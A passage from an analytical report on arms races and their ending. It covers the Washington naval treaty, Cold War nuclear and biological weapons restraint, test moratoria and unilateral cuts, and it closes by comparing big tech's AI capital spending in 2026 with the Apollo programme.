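If everyone had finished these ships, the ratio of American to British to Japanese tonnage would have been about 5 to 3.4 to 2.5. Britain would have lost its lead, and Japan would have had half the American tonnage instead of the 60 per cent the treaty gave it. Both countries got a better ratio from the treaty than they could have expected from the race.

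Without an agreement, the United States, Britain and Japan would probably not have finished all the warships they had planned. The United States could most easily afford to, and it would surely have completed the ships that were nearly ready. Congress might have cancelled many of the others, especially if Japan had slowed down. Britain was paying off enormous war debts, but it would probably have built its four battle cruisers rather than let the American fleet pull ahead. Japan would probably have completed the four large ships already in its yards and delayed the rest. The earthquake that destroyed much of Tokyo and Yokohama in September 1923 would then have forced further cuts.

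Exhaustion would probably have slowed the race by the mid-1920s, after the three navies had added perhaps a dozen large ships, but it is much less likely to have made all three stop at once and start almost no large ships for fifteen years. A government that is short of money suspends the ships it has barely begun and finishes the ones that are nearly done. The United States instead scrapped a battleship that was about three-quarters complete, and only because the others were scrapping ships too. The navies also found money for cruisers, whose construction should have fallen as well if the money had run out.

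Lost interest explains even less, since Britain and Japan went back to building battleships as soon as they could. By 1937 they had new enemies and larger budgets, so the timing does not prove that the treaty alone had held them back. But it can hardly be a coincidence that Britain ordered work on those two ships to start on the first legal day. The Washington treaty was a mixed case, in which a shortage of money led the rivals to negotiate and the agreement set how much each gave up. Hughes said that no naval power should have to make such sacrifices alone, and none of the three had offered to do so.

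### When stronger states accept limits

Money often seems to matter in this way in other agreements too. Lippert and Jordan Becker studied 29 agreements on non-nuclear forces in Europe since the First World War to see when the stronger side gave up some of its lead. They looked at whether that side thought the wider world was becoming more peaceful, whether it thought the military balance was dangerously unstable, and whether it was short of resources.

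The stronger side kept its advantage in 22 of the 29 cases. It gave up part of its lead in five of the nine cases where it was short of resources, but in only two of the other twenty. All three conditions were present in four cases, and the stronger side made concessions in each. These were the Washington treaty, in which Britain accepted equality with the United States; the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles; the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe; and the Belfast Agreement of 1998. Lippert and Becker judged that the powers were not short of resources when they signed the London treaty of 1930, which largely kept the existing balance.

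They had expected a shortage of resources to be necessary but not sufficient. The two exceptions are evidence that it is not necessary. These were Britain's naval agreement with Germany in 1935 and the ceasefire that Russia accepted in Georgia in 2008, when it could probably have taken the capital.

A more serious limitation is that the sample contains only agreements that governments signed, so we can't tell from it how often a shortage of money leads to no agreement. Many of the cases were also peace settlements or demilitarised islands rather than races, and whether a government felt poor was a judgement based on speeches and histories. The Global Governance Institute's *Stabilizing Europe's Security Architecture After the Russo-Ukraine War* counts about half of some thirty such agreements as at least partly successful, but Lippert measures success mainly by whether the parties avoided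 war, not by whether they spent less on weapons.

The stronger side did not accept a position below its rival's in any of the 29 agreements, and it accepted equality in only three. A leader that expects to lose its lead if the race continues may therefore sign while it is still ahead, as Britain did in 1922. A rival that hopes to overtake the leader has less reason to sign, because the agreement would probably stop it at equality or below. Japan accepted 60 per cent in 1922, when the likely alternative was 50, and left the agreement once its leaders believed they could do better without limits.

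## Whether money, ideas or treaties ended the nuclear build-up

The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, have cut their nuclear arsenals by more than four-fifths since the mid-1980s. In the late 1980s the Soviet economy was failing, Soviet leaders had adopted new ideas about security, and the two governments were signing treaties. Any of these could have ended the build-up, and historians still disagree about which explanation is right.

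The American figures below are totals that the US government has declassified. The Soviet and Russian ones are outside estimates. All are rounded.

| Year | American warheads | Soviet or Russian warheads | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | 31,000 | 8,000 | American peak |
| 1972 | 27,000 | 14,000 | First limits on long-range missiles and missile defences |
| 1986 | 23,000 | 40,000 | Soviet peak |
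| 1991 | 19,000 | 29,000 | Signing of the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) |
| 2023 | 3,700 | 4,500 | Russian suspension of New START |

The American nuclear stockpile peaked five years before any treaty limited missiles, so no treaty ended its growth. The United States was partly replacing one kind of weapon with another. From the late 1960s it retired thousands of short-range and air-defence weapons, but the number of warheads on its long-range missiles and bombers roughly doubled during the 1970s.

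### What the 1972 limits left out

President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements in Moscow in May 1972. One of them, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, allowed each country two missile-defence sites with up to 100 interceptors at each, and a later protocol cut this to one site. If one country can stop 100 warheads, its rival can cancel the effect by adding 100 more, so limiting defences removes a reason to build weapons. *The Purposes of Arms Control* also argues that a country that can block retaliation may be tempted to strike first.

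The other agreement froze the number of launchers, meaning missile silos and submarine tubes, for five years. The United States could keep 1,054 silos and up to 710 tubes, and the Soviet Union about 1,618 silos and up to 950 tubes. The agreement didn't limit warheads, and engineers had just learned to put several on one missile and aim each at a different target. The United States stayed within the freeze while fitting three warheads to each of 550 land-based missiles and about ten to each of 496 submarine missiles, for a total of more than 6,000.

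In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, John Maurer (not the naval historian of the same name) argues that Nixon's government wanted disarmament, stability and advantage from the ABM Treaty all at once. He notes that even equal limits can favour one side if they restrict weapons that are more useful to the other. The launcher freeze fits this description well, because the Soviet Union had been adding silos rapidly, while the United States had stopped adding them years before but led in multiple warheads. It therefore halted the Soviet silo build-up while leaving the United States free to keep adding multiple warheads to its missiles.

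The American advantage was brief because the Soviet Union began deploying its own multiple-warhead missiles in the mid-1970s, the largest of which could carry ten warheads. The total Soviet stockpile almost tripled between 1972 and 1986. The 1972 agreement did limit launchers, but it shifted the race to warheads, much as the Washington treaty had shifted naval competition from battleships to cruisers.

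Later treaties went further. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 abolished all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and let each side's inspectors watch the other destroy them. START, signed in July 1991, limited each country to 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers carrying 6,000 warheads, as counted under the treaty's rules.

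Even the INF Treaty did not require anyone to destroy the warheads. An American official told the Senate in 1988 that verifying their destruction would be too intrusive (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026, *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race*). Coe and Vaynman describe this problem, in which inspectors would see more than their hosts can accept.

### The Soviet economy

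*Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (Brooks and Wohlforth, 2000) makes the fullest case that economic decline drove the Soviet retreat. Soviet growth had been slowing since 1960, and the slowdown worsened sharply in the mid-1970s. In the ten years before Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985, the American economy grew about one percentage point a year faster than the Soviet one. Before the First World War, Britain's growth had trailed Germany's by only 0.8 points a year, which was enough to alarm British politicians.

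The Soviet Union was also spending 15 to 20 per cent of its output on defence, at least four times the American share, and subsidising its allies in Eastern Europe. It was far behind in electronics, on which the next generation of weapons would depend. In 1987 it made 51,000 personal computers, while the United States made more than 8.6 million. Western firms were cutting the cost of research by forming alliances and spreading production across countries, but the Soviet Union was shut out of these arrangements.

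In October 1986, Gorbachev told the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, that another round of the arms race would be "beyond our capabilities" and that the Soviet Union would lose it. Exhaustion here means that one rival expected to be unable to pay for the race.

However, Gorbachev at first increased military spending in his five-year plan for 1986 to 1990, because he expected reform to make the economy grow faster. It didn't, and the budget deficit rose from 2.4 per cent of output in 1986 to 8.8 per cent in 1988. Brooks and Wohlforth argue that his foreign policy became truly radical only then. In December 1988 he announced that the Soviet Union would cut half a million troops without asking for anything in return.

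The best evidence for the economic explanation comes from officials who disliked Gorbachev's ideas. Dmitry Yazov, his defence minister, helped lead the failed coup against him in August 1991, yet said afterwards that there had been no alternative to cutting back. If even hard-liners accepted this, economic pressure may have mattered more than new ideas.

### New thinking

English (2002), in *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End*, replied that this leaves out the people who changed the policy. Gorbachev and his advisers called their ideas "new thinking". The historian David Holloway explains that it held that nuclear weapons required a new approach to international politics, and that human interests such as peace came before those of any class. A Soviet leader who believed this would have reason to give up missiles even if he could afford them. In this report's terms, this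 is a form of lost interest, because military superiority no longer seemed to bring security.

English accepts that economic decline was necessary for reform but denies that it was sufficient. He writes that much of the old leadership was content to "muddle through indefinitely" and that conservatives obstructed arms control throughout. He thinks Gorbachev intended radical change from the start and talked about economic necessity because that was the best way to persuade his opponents.

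The two sides disagree less than they appear to. In *From Old Thinking to New Thinking in Qualitative Research*, their reply to English, Brooks and Wohlforth (2002) say they claimed only that decline made retreat the most likely response, not that it made retreat inevitable. They also challenge English to show what else the hard-liners would have done. English pointed to General Makhmut Gareev, who recalled wanting to abandon poor client states, stay out of Afghanistan and stop matching every American weapon. Brooks and Wohlforth reply that these steps were themselves retrenchment. But Gareev also wanted a crash programme in military electronics, on the scale of the Soviet effort to build hydrogen bombs and missiles in the 1950s. The programme would probably have failed, but trying it would have kept the race going for years.

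Some of the new ideas came from abroad. Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* credits networks of scientists and doctors from both blocs, including the Pugwash movement, with influencing Soviet policy. The physicist Evgeny Velikhov, for example, met American arms control experts in the early 1980s, travelled to Britain with Gorbachev in December 1984 and became one of his close advisers. Velikhov's colleague Roald Sagdeev, one of the three physicists who published their recollections in 2026, led studies advising the Soviet government not to copy American plans for missile defence in space.

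The scientists also showed that inspection could work. In July 1986 American seismologists began setting up three stations around the Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan, and Soviet seismologists later went to Nevada. American negotiators had refused to limit nuclear cruise missiles at sea, saying that nobody could tell them from conventional ones without intrusive checks. On 5 July 1989 Velikhov borrowed a Soviet cruiser, the *Slava*, for a day, and a detector on a helicopter 70 metres away picked up neutrons from a nuclear warhead on board.

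Von Hippel and colleagues took part in these events and naturally think their involvement mattered. Their account is convincing about access, since Velikhov could reach Gorbachev and get permission for visits that earlier Soviet governments would have refused. It is weaker evidence that Gorbachev would have chosen differently without them.

### Moscow's answer to Star Wars

On 23 March 1983 President Reagan announced a research programme to defend the United States against missiles, partly with weapons in space. It became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars. According to a popular account, the Soviet Union gave up the arms race because it could not afford to match SDI. A year after taking power, Gorbachev told the Politburo that the Americans were using SDI to put pressure on the country, "to exhaust us". The historian Sarah Paine quoted this remark on the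 Dwarkesh Podcast.

Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* uses the papers of Vitalii Kataev, an adviser to the Communist Party secretary who oversaw the defence industry, to show that the Soviet government at first tried to match the US Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). A commission under Velikhov had concluded that even prototypes of laser and particle-beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000, but the arms industry saw a chance to get money. On 15 July 1985 the government approved two huge research programmes, one for defences on the ground and one for weapons in space. They were meant to make a full missile defence possible by 1995, although nobody committed to building one.

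The programmes were less expensive than they looked. Most were already under way, and the industry had included unrelated projects, such as the Buran spaceplane and the Mir space station, to protect their budgets. Few of the new programmes got past the planning stage. Podvig concludes that the response to SDI probably didn't measurably increase the strain on the Soviet economy, though military spending as a whole was a heavy burden.

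The most visible project was Skif, a laser weapon for attacking satellites. The industry rushed to finish a test spacecraft, but by early 1987 Soviet leaders worried that it would embarrass them in arms talks. In February they cancelled the experiments that resembled weapons tests. The spacecraft flew on 15 May but failed to reach orbit because of a software error. Work on its successor had stopped by September.

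Meanwhile the Soviet Union had found a cheaper way to counter SDI. In October 1986 Reagan and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik, where the Soviets offered deep cuts in missiles but withdrew the offer when Reagan would not limit SDI. Two days later the Politburo asked for ways to defeat an American missile defence. The plans were ready by July 1987. Missiles could burn their engines for less time, spin so that lasers would not heat one spot, and release decoys. One design gave a large missile eight separate second stages, so that the defence would face eight targets almost at once. Other weapons would attack the American satellites.

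Most of these measures used proven technology, and the Soviet Union never had to deploy the missile countermeasures. Because its leaders knew they were available, they felt confident enough to stop insisting on limits to SDI, and they signed the INF Treaty that December. SDI therefore contributed to the Soviet retreat only in that Soviet leaders learned they could ignore it. Podvig thinks the programme delayed disarmament, because it strengthened officials who wanted to keep competing and because, until 1987, the Soviets refused to cut missiles unless the American defence was limited.

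His findings show that this programme did not bankrupt anyone, and that a rival with a cheap countermeasure need not follow a leader into an expensive new technology. Money may still have been important in other ways.

### Whether each side was really reacting to the other

These explanations apply only if there was a race to end, and sceptics doubt that the United States and the Soviet Union were simply responding to each other. The American strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued in the 1970s that the idea of a spiral did not fit the figures, since American spending on long-range nuclear forces had fallen while Soviet forces grew. Warhead totals give this view some support, as the American stockpile shrank by about a quarter between 1967 and 1986 while the Soviet one grew fivefold.

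Soviet weapons often had domestic origins too. Most of the projects in the 1985 programmes predated SDI, and the ministries that proposed them paid little attention to their effect on the strategic balance. But Podvig also found a clear case of reaction to the United States, when the Soviet government approved an anti-satellite missile for fighter aircraft on 27 November 1984, two weeks after the second test of a similar American weapon.

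The total number of warheads is also a crude measure of what each side was reacting to. The Soviet Union could fear more accurate American missiles even as the United States scrapped old artillery shells. So the sceptics are right that neither side copied the other's numbers, but the rivalry still shaped what each side built and helped the arms industries get funding for it. The Soviet government could therefore cut some weapons for its own reasons, without waiting for the United States to do the same.

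### What the dates favour

The Soviet warhead stockpile roughly doubled between 1975 and 1986, although economic growth collapsed in the mid-1970s and Brezhnev and his two successors restrained military spending. This suggests that economic decline was not enough to end the build-up. Brooks and Wohlforth reasonably answer that leaders need several years to recognise a trend and will try easier remedies first. That explains why the largest changes in Soviet foreign policy came in 1988 and 1989. It explains the nuclear decisions less well, because the offers at Reykjavik, the end of Skif and the INF Treaty all came earlier, while Gorbachev's plan still provided for higher military spending. Podvig found that moving resources to civilian use did not become prominent in internal discussions until about 1988.

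Fear of future costs could still have influenced Gorbachev in 1986, as his warning to the Politburo suggests. But his predecessors had also heard gloomy reports about the economy and had not offered to abolish whole classes of missiles.

If ideas ended the build-up, change should have come soon after Gorbachev took power, before the financial crisis. The dates fit this explanation better, but not perfectly, because his government approved the programmes to match SDI four months after he took power. The ideas were also old, as Holloway points out, so they cannot explain the timing without a leader who held them and a crisis that made others listen.

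Warhead totals did not always fall after a treaty, as they should have if treaties were the main cause of the reductions. The Soviet stockpile kept growing for years after the 1972 agreements. The later treaties fit the timing better, but the Soviet total peaked a year before the INF Treaty, and START did not take effect until December 1994. By then the American stockpile had fallen to about 11,000, partly because of reductions that the American and Soviet presidents had announced in 1991 without a treaty.

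The negotiations probably had an effect before any limits applied. In 1985 the Soviet politicians who disliked the arms industry's plans had no alternative to propose. Once talks with Reagan were making progress, they could argue that putting a laser in orbit would spoil a deal. Inspection also helped make the deals acceptable to both governments, and START set a limit on long-range warheads that would have been hard to break secretly.

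New thinking and negotiation therefore best explain why the nuclear race reversed in 1986 and 1987, rather than five years earlier or later. Economic decline explains why Gorbachev's opponents could not stop him, and why Russia did not rebuild in the 1990s. By then Russia was poor enough to sell the uranium from its weapons. From 1993 to 2013 it diluted 500 tons from about 20,000 warheads and sold it as fuel for American power stations, for roughly $17 billion. A richer Soviet Union under Gorbachev might still have signed the INF Treaty, but it would have been less likely to make so many other concessions.

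### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It took effect in 2011 and limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would respect the limits.

President Putin offered to keep to the limits after the treaty expired, but President Trump declined. His secretary of state, Marco Rubio, wanted a new agreement that included China. Lewis and Stein discussed reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked (*(Just Like) New START is Over*, 2026). When the six months were up, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue at all (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In late September a Kremlin spokesman said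 talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and discussed nuclear weapons as a group for the first time. They promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" but agreed no limits. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls this useful but badly insufficient, because the three countries, with Britain and France, have held such a dialogue since 2010 without tangible results.

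It is too early to tell how much New START restrained the United States and Russia. Von Hippel and colleagues estimate that the world's stockpile has probably grown by a few hundred warheads in the past three years, but they attribute this to China, which the treaty never covered. If the treaty did restrain the United States and Russia, the number of warheads they deploy should now start to rise. Both countries could deploy more fairly quickly by loading stored warheads onto missiles that have room for them. The Arms Control Association wants all five countries to freeze the size of their forces and promise not to add warheads to existing missiles, a step the 1972 launcher freeze allowed.

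## Whether one side can end a race by stopping first

A government can cut its forces without waiting for a treaty, as Gorbachev did with Soviet troops in 1988. In the prisoner's dilemma this looks foolish, because the side that holds back alone gets the worst result. The psychologist Charles Osgood argued in 1962 that it could still make sense if both sides were arming mainly out of fear. One country would announce a small cut, carry it out and invite a response. If the rival also made a cut, the first country could go further. Osgood wanted the first country to keep enough nuclear weapons to retaliate throughout, so that a failed gesture would not be a disaster.

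### When only one side loses interest

Richardson's equations show how hard it is for one side to end a race by stopping first. With g and h both at −15, the two countries' arsenals shrank from 100 units each. Suppose instead that only the first country loses interest, while the rival's ambition, h, stays at 10. In the first period the first country's arsenal changes by 30 − 20 − 15, or −5, and the rival's by 30 − 20 + 10, or +20, so the total rises from 200 to 215. In the second period the first country starts building again because it now faces 120 units instead of 100.

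With these values, the combined total changes each period by a tenth of its current value plus g + h. When the total is 200 and h is 10, the total falls immediately only if g is below −30. The table compares the mild loss of interest with a much stronger one.

| Periods completed | g = −15: first country | g = −15: rival | g = −40: first country | g = −40: rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
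| 1 | 95 | 120 | 70 | 120 |
| 2 | 97 | 135 | 52 | 127 |
| 3 | 103 | 147 | 40 | 127 |
| 4 | 111 | 158 | 30 | 124 |

With g at −40, the rival does cut back in response, but only after the first country has given up 60 of its 100 units. The first country eventually has nothing left, and the rival settles at 50, the level its own ambition supports.

The rival also has to believe the cuts are real. If the first country has disarmed completely but the rival thinks it still has 100 units, the rival moves toward 200 units instead of 50. An AI company that paused alone would have a similar problem if its competitors could not verify the pause. The rival follows much more readily if it has little ambition of its own.

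### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, and in February 1970 he added toxins. The country destroyed its stocks over the next few years and kept only defensive research. Officials considered the weapons unpredictable and of little military use, especially for a country with nuclear weapons. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* describes the programme as having just reached fruition after 25 years, so the technology had not simply failed.

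The Soviet Union could see much of the American biological weapons program being dismantled. American and foreign reporters watched the disposal, and in August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured former weapons buildings that were about to become cancer laboratories. He complained that the visit was superficial. Seeing an empty building could not rule out that the work had moved to a university or a drug company.

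The United States had also given the Soviets a reason for doubt. Since 1965 the FBI and the Army had been feeding false information about American weapons research to Soviet intelligence. After Nixon's announcement, a double agent continued to report that the United States had a secret offensive programme. The White House and the CIA learned of the deception only in early 1971 and stopped it by the middle of the year. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes the view that the deception may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, concluded from interviews with former officials and scientists that the deception did not affect the decision. The later party documents he obtained never mention it.

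At the end of 1971, two years after Nixon's announcement, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own programme. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, attributes this mostly to domestic causes. The existing programme had achieved so little in the late 1960s that the military considered ending it. Some officers thought nuclear weapons made it unnecessary, and Nixon's decision may have strengthened their case. But Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money for Soviet biology, which was far behind the West in genetics. He argued that the Americans would use genetic engineering to make new weapons. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the weapons programme, supported him.

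Ovchinnikov thought the party leadership would never pay for medicines, and reportedly said, "Offer one weapon and you'll get full support." The quotation may be apocryphal, and Zilinskas relied mainly on interviews because the decision papers are still secret. But his account fits the weapons the Soviets built, which could not reach the continental United States outside Alaska. Their likely targets were therefore in Europe and China, which had fought border clashes with the Soviet Union in 1969.

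In April 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which prohibits developing, making or keeping such weapons. Britain's draft had included inspections and a ban on research, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both. The Soviet programme grew to between 40 and 50 research and production sites, some of which could have started making thousands of tons of agents within a year. The head of one laboratory defected to Britain in October 1989 and told Western officials about the work. American and British leaders and diplomats then pressed Moscow as many as fifteen times in little more than a year to shut the programme down, without success.

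American restraint therefore did not end the competition, but it probably did not cause the Soviet expansion either. Ovchinnikov and Smirnov would have found it even easier to argue for expansion if the Americans had openly continued. The United States gave up little that it wanted, which helps explain why it did not restart its programme after learning of the Soviet one.

### The test moratorium of 1958

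Nuclear tests are much harder to hide. At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union announced a unilateral halt to its tests. It had just finished a large series, and the United States was about to begin one, so Moscow gave up little at first by stopping.

It still put President Eisenhower under pressure, because people around the world were worried about radioactive fallout. He had wanted a halt himself. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) quotes his complaint in 1954 that everyone seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". But he waited for scientists from both sides to study detection first. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton, the force of a thousand tons of TNT, and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons.

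On 22 August, the day after the scientists finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the others did too. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all rushed through more tests in September and October, then stopped. The Soviet gesture therefore led to an informal agreement within about seven months, though the Soviet Union had resumed testing in the meantime.

The agreement lasted almost three years. Military leaders on both sides wanted to resume testing, and in August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would. Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September, after three Soviet explosions, and the United States returned to atmospheric testing the following April. The two countries made up for much of the pause by testing more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. They and Britain had carried out 231 atmospheric tests in the six years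 to 1958.

A Soviet negotiator, Semyon Tsarapkin, said his country had resumed nuclear testing because the Americans were ahead in weapons development, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. He had an obvious interest in justifying the decision, but a halt tends to preserve the leader's advantage, so a follower who still wants to catch up has a reason to resume.

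### The partial ban of 1963

Kennedy tried a smaller step on 10 June 1963. In a speech at American University, he promised that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Khrushchev called it the best speech by an American president since Roosevelt. Negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July and ten days later initialled a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

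The two sides had already been negotiating for almost five years, so the speed is a little misleading. They had failed to agree on inspections of suspicious underground tremors. The Americans had lowered their demand from 20 inspections a year to between eight and ten, and Kennedy would have considered five or six. Khrushchev never offered more than three, and he withdrew that offer in July 1963. The negotiators therefore left underground tests out of the treaty, and each country could monitor the rest from outside the other's territory.

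The treaty greatly reduced fallout, though France and China kept testing in the atmosphere. It did little to slow weapons development. In August 1963, the month they signed the treaty, American officials began preparing more powerful underground tests, which soon became routine. Khrushchev had found Kennedy's promise easy to match partly because both countries could go on testing underground.

### Gorbachev's halt of 1985 to 1987

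Gorbachev stopped all Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to join him. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Offer to Open Test Sites* reported that he offered that December to let American inspectors visit Soviet test sites if remote instruments left any doubt, but that Washington refused to link inspections to a moratorium. From July 1986, American seismologists were also monitoring for tests near the main Soviet site. The Reagan administration therefore had good reason to believe that the Soviets had stopped. It kept testing because it wanted to develop new warheads and check old ones, and because underground tests caused little of the public alarm that had worried Eisenhower.

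*Nuclear Explosions* reports that *Pravda* counted 24 American tests during the Soviet halt, including four that Washington had not announced. A few days earlier, senior Soviet officials had told the party leadership in a secret memorandum that the halt had been of great political importance but that extending it might harm Soviet security (Wilson Center, *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilaterial Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing*, 1986). They proposed to resume testing only after the first American test of 1987, and to announce this late in the week, when the Western press gave world events the fullest coverage.

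The United States tested in early February, and the Soviet Union followed on 26 February, according to a chronology by the Federation of American Scientists. A Soviet general said that the halt in testing had not weakened the country but had nearly upset its military parity with the United States, The Christian Science Monitor reported in *End to Soviet test ban*. By mid-September the Soviets had carried out 16 tests.

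The memorandum suggests that the halt was partly meant to compete for world opinion. It was also more than propaganda, since the Soviet Union went 19 months without testing and planned to return only to its earlier rate. In September 1987 the Soviet and American governments agreed to begin full-scale talks by December on ending tests, as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Stage 16th Underground Nuclear Test Since Moratorium* reported. But they were also close to agreeing on the INF Treaty, and better relations explain the talks at least as well as the halt does.

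### The reductions of September 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove such weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. He also took the country's bombers off alert. Bush asked the Soviet Union to respond but did not wait for an answer. Gorbachev announced similar cuts on 5 October and added a one-year halt to nuclear tests.

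This was the fastest and largest response to any of these gestures, although the two sides could check very little. Satellite images could show whether bombers stood ready on a runway, but not how many nuclear artillery shells remained in a bunker. Neither president offered inspections. Outside analysts still estimate that Russia has well over a thousand short-range warheads, and other governments cannot confirm how fully it carried out the cuts. The United States also kept some warheads for sea-launched cruise missiles in storage, and did not decide to retire them until 2010.

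Gorbachev responded quickly because he had his own reasons to make the cuts. The Soviet Union was breaking up after the failed coup in August, and neither government wanted thousands of small, portable weapons scattered across it. Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92*, write that Moscow's reasons closely matched Washington's, and that the Soviets were especially worried about controlling the weapons in Central Asia and the Caucasus. Bush's announcement let Gorbachev make cuts that served his own interests without appearing to surrender.

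Air & Space Forces Magazine's *When the Nuke Plan Changed* reports that the historian Raymond Garthoff described the exchange as an arms race in reverse. In Richardson's terms, g and h were both negative for these weapons by then. The exchange is therefore good evidence that one side's restraint can speed up cuts its rival already wants, but weak evidence that restraint can persuade a rival that wants to keep competing to stop.

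### Racing a rival who was not running

A country can also keep racing because it does not know that its rival has stopped or never started. The United States spent three years on Apollo before the Soviet Union approved a landing programme, and it had made similar mistakes earlier.

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, began largely because scientists feared that Germany would build one first. In 1942 the German army decided that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and most of the remaining work went into a small experimental reactor. By early 1944 British intelligence doubted that Germany had a serious bomb programme. That November an American mission searching for German nuclear research found papers in Strasbourg showing that the Germans had not even achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction.

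The American project did not slow down. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left its laboratory at Los Alamos in December 1944, after hearing that the Germans had given up, but almost nobody followed him. He later recalled that some colleagues wanted to see whether the bomb would work and others hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in September 1944 that they might use the bomb against Japan. The first test took place on 16 July 1945, ten weeks after Germany surrendered.

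The discovery removed the original reason for the project, but by then its leaders had found others and the government had built most of the expensive factories. The same news might have mattered more in 1942, when Roosevelt's government was still deciding whether to build them. Even then, the war with Japan would have been a strong reason to continue.

During the "missile gap" scare, the Soviet Union was building intercontinental missiles, but far more slowly than many Americans believed. Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning them out like sausages, and American intelligence forecast that he would have hundreds by the early 1960s. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on the charge that Eisenhower had let the country fall behind. American satellites began returning photographs of the Soviet Union in August 1960. By September 1961 the official estimate had fallen to between 10 and 25 launchers,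 and the true number was probably a handful.

The new intelligence made the government more confident, and in October 1961 a senior Pentagon official, Roswell Gilpatric, publicly declared that the United States was well ahead. The intelligence also made it easier for McNamara to refuse the Air Force, which wanted several thousand Minuteman missiles. But the build-up continued. Kennedy had asked for more Minuteman production in March 1961, weeks after McNamara told reporters that there was no missile gap, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 of the missiles.

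Soviet secrecy had contributed to the mistake. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, the Soviets feared that inspectors looking for nuclear tests might discover how much the Soviet Union had exaggerated its stock of deliverable weapons. Burr and Montford quote Khrushchev's memoirs, in which he wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". He was protecting an exaggeration that was encouraging the Americans to build more weapons.

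McNamara said in 1967 that the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans, and that the Soviet build-up was partly a reaction to the American one. The United States could count existing Soviet missiles by satellite, but McNamara had been choosing a force for the late 1960s, so he had to guess how many the Soviets would build.

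## Whether money could run out in frontier AI

The biggest investors in AI know more about each other's plans than McNamara knew about the Soviet Union's, because American companies tell their shareholders every three months what they plan to spend. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) compares the four largest investors' January and October 2026 plans for capital spending, which is money spent on lasting assets such as data centres and chips.

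| Planned capital spending for 2026, in billions of dollars | January | October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet, which owns Google | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 170 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Total | 630 or more | 720–740 |

The four spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. That brought their spending to about $515 billion by the end of September, and their plans for the year leave $205–225 billion for the last three months. Unless they exceed those plans, they will spend about the same in the fourth quarter as in the third.

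They have also promised to spend far more later. Bloomberg counted over $3 trillion in future commitments by these four companies and Oracle, according to Stanciuc's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (2026). About $1.3 trillion is for leases that have not started, some of which run for 30 years, and $1.9 trillion is for other orders. Alphabet's share is more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times what it was a year before. Some of the money is for things other than data centres, such as films and consumer gadgets. But the count leaves out existing leases and debt, according to IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026).

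This spending has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning their capital spending exceeds the cash their operations bring in. Amazon's free cash flow fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year (Chittum 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). These companies are still very profitable, but they now have to use savings or outside money to keep building at this pace.

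### The comparison with Apollo

NASA spent about $5.9 billion in 1966, its peak year, or 0.7 per cent of that year's American output of about $813 billion. The four companies plan to spend as much as $740 billion in one year, which is more than 2 per cent of American output, now above $31 trillion a year. The $740 billion is also more than twice the cost of the whole Apollo programme, adjusted for inflation.

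The comparison exaggerates the burden on the United States. The companies build data centres all over the world, and $740 billion is only about 0.6 per cent of world output. Amazon's total includes warehouses, and all four companies buy computers for work other than AI. But even if only half the money went on AI in the United States, it would be over 1 per cent of American output, well above NASA's share.

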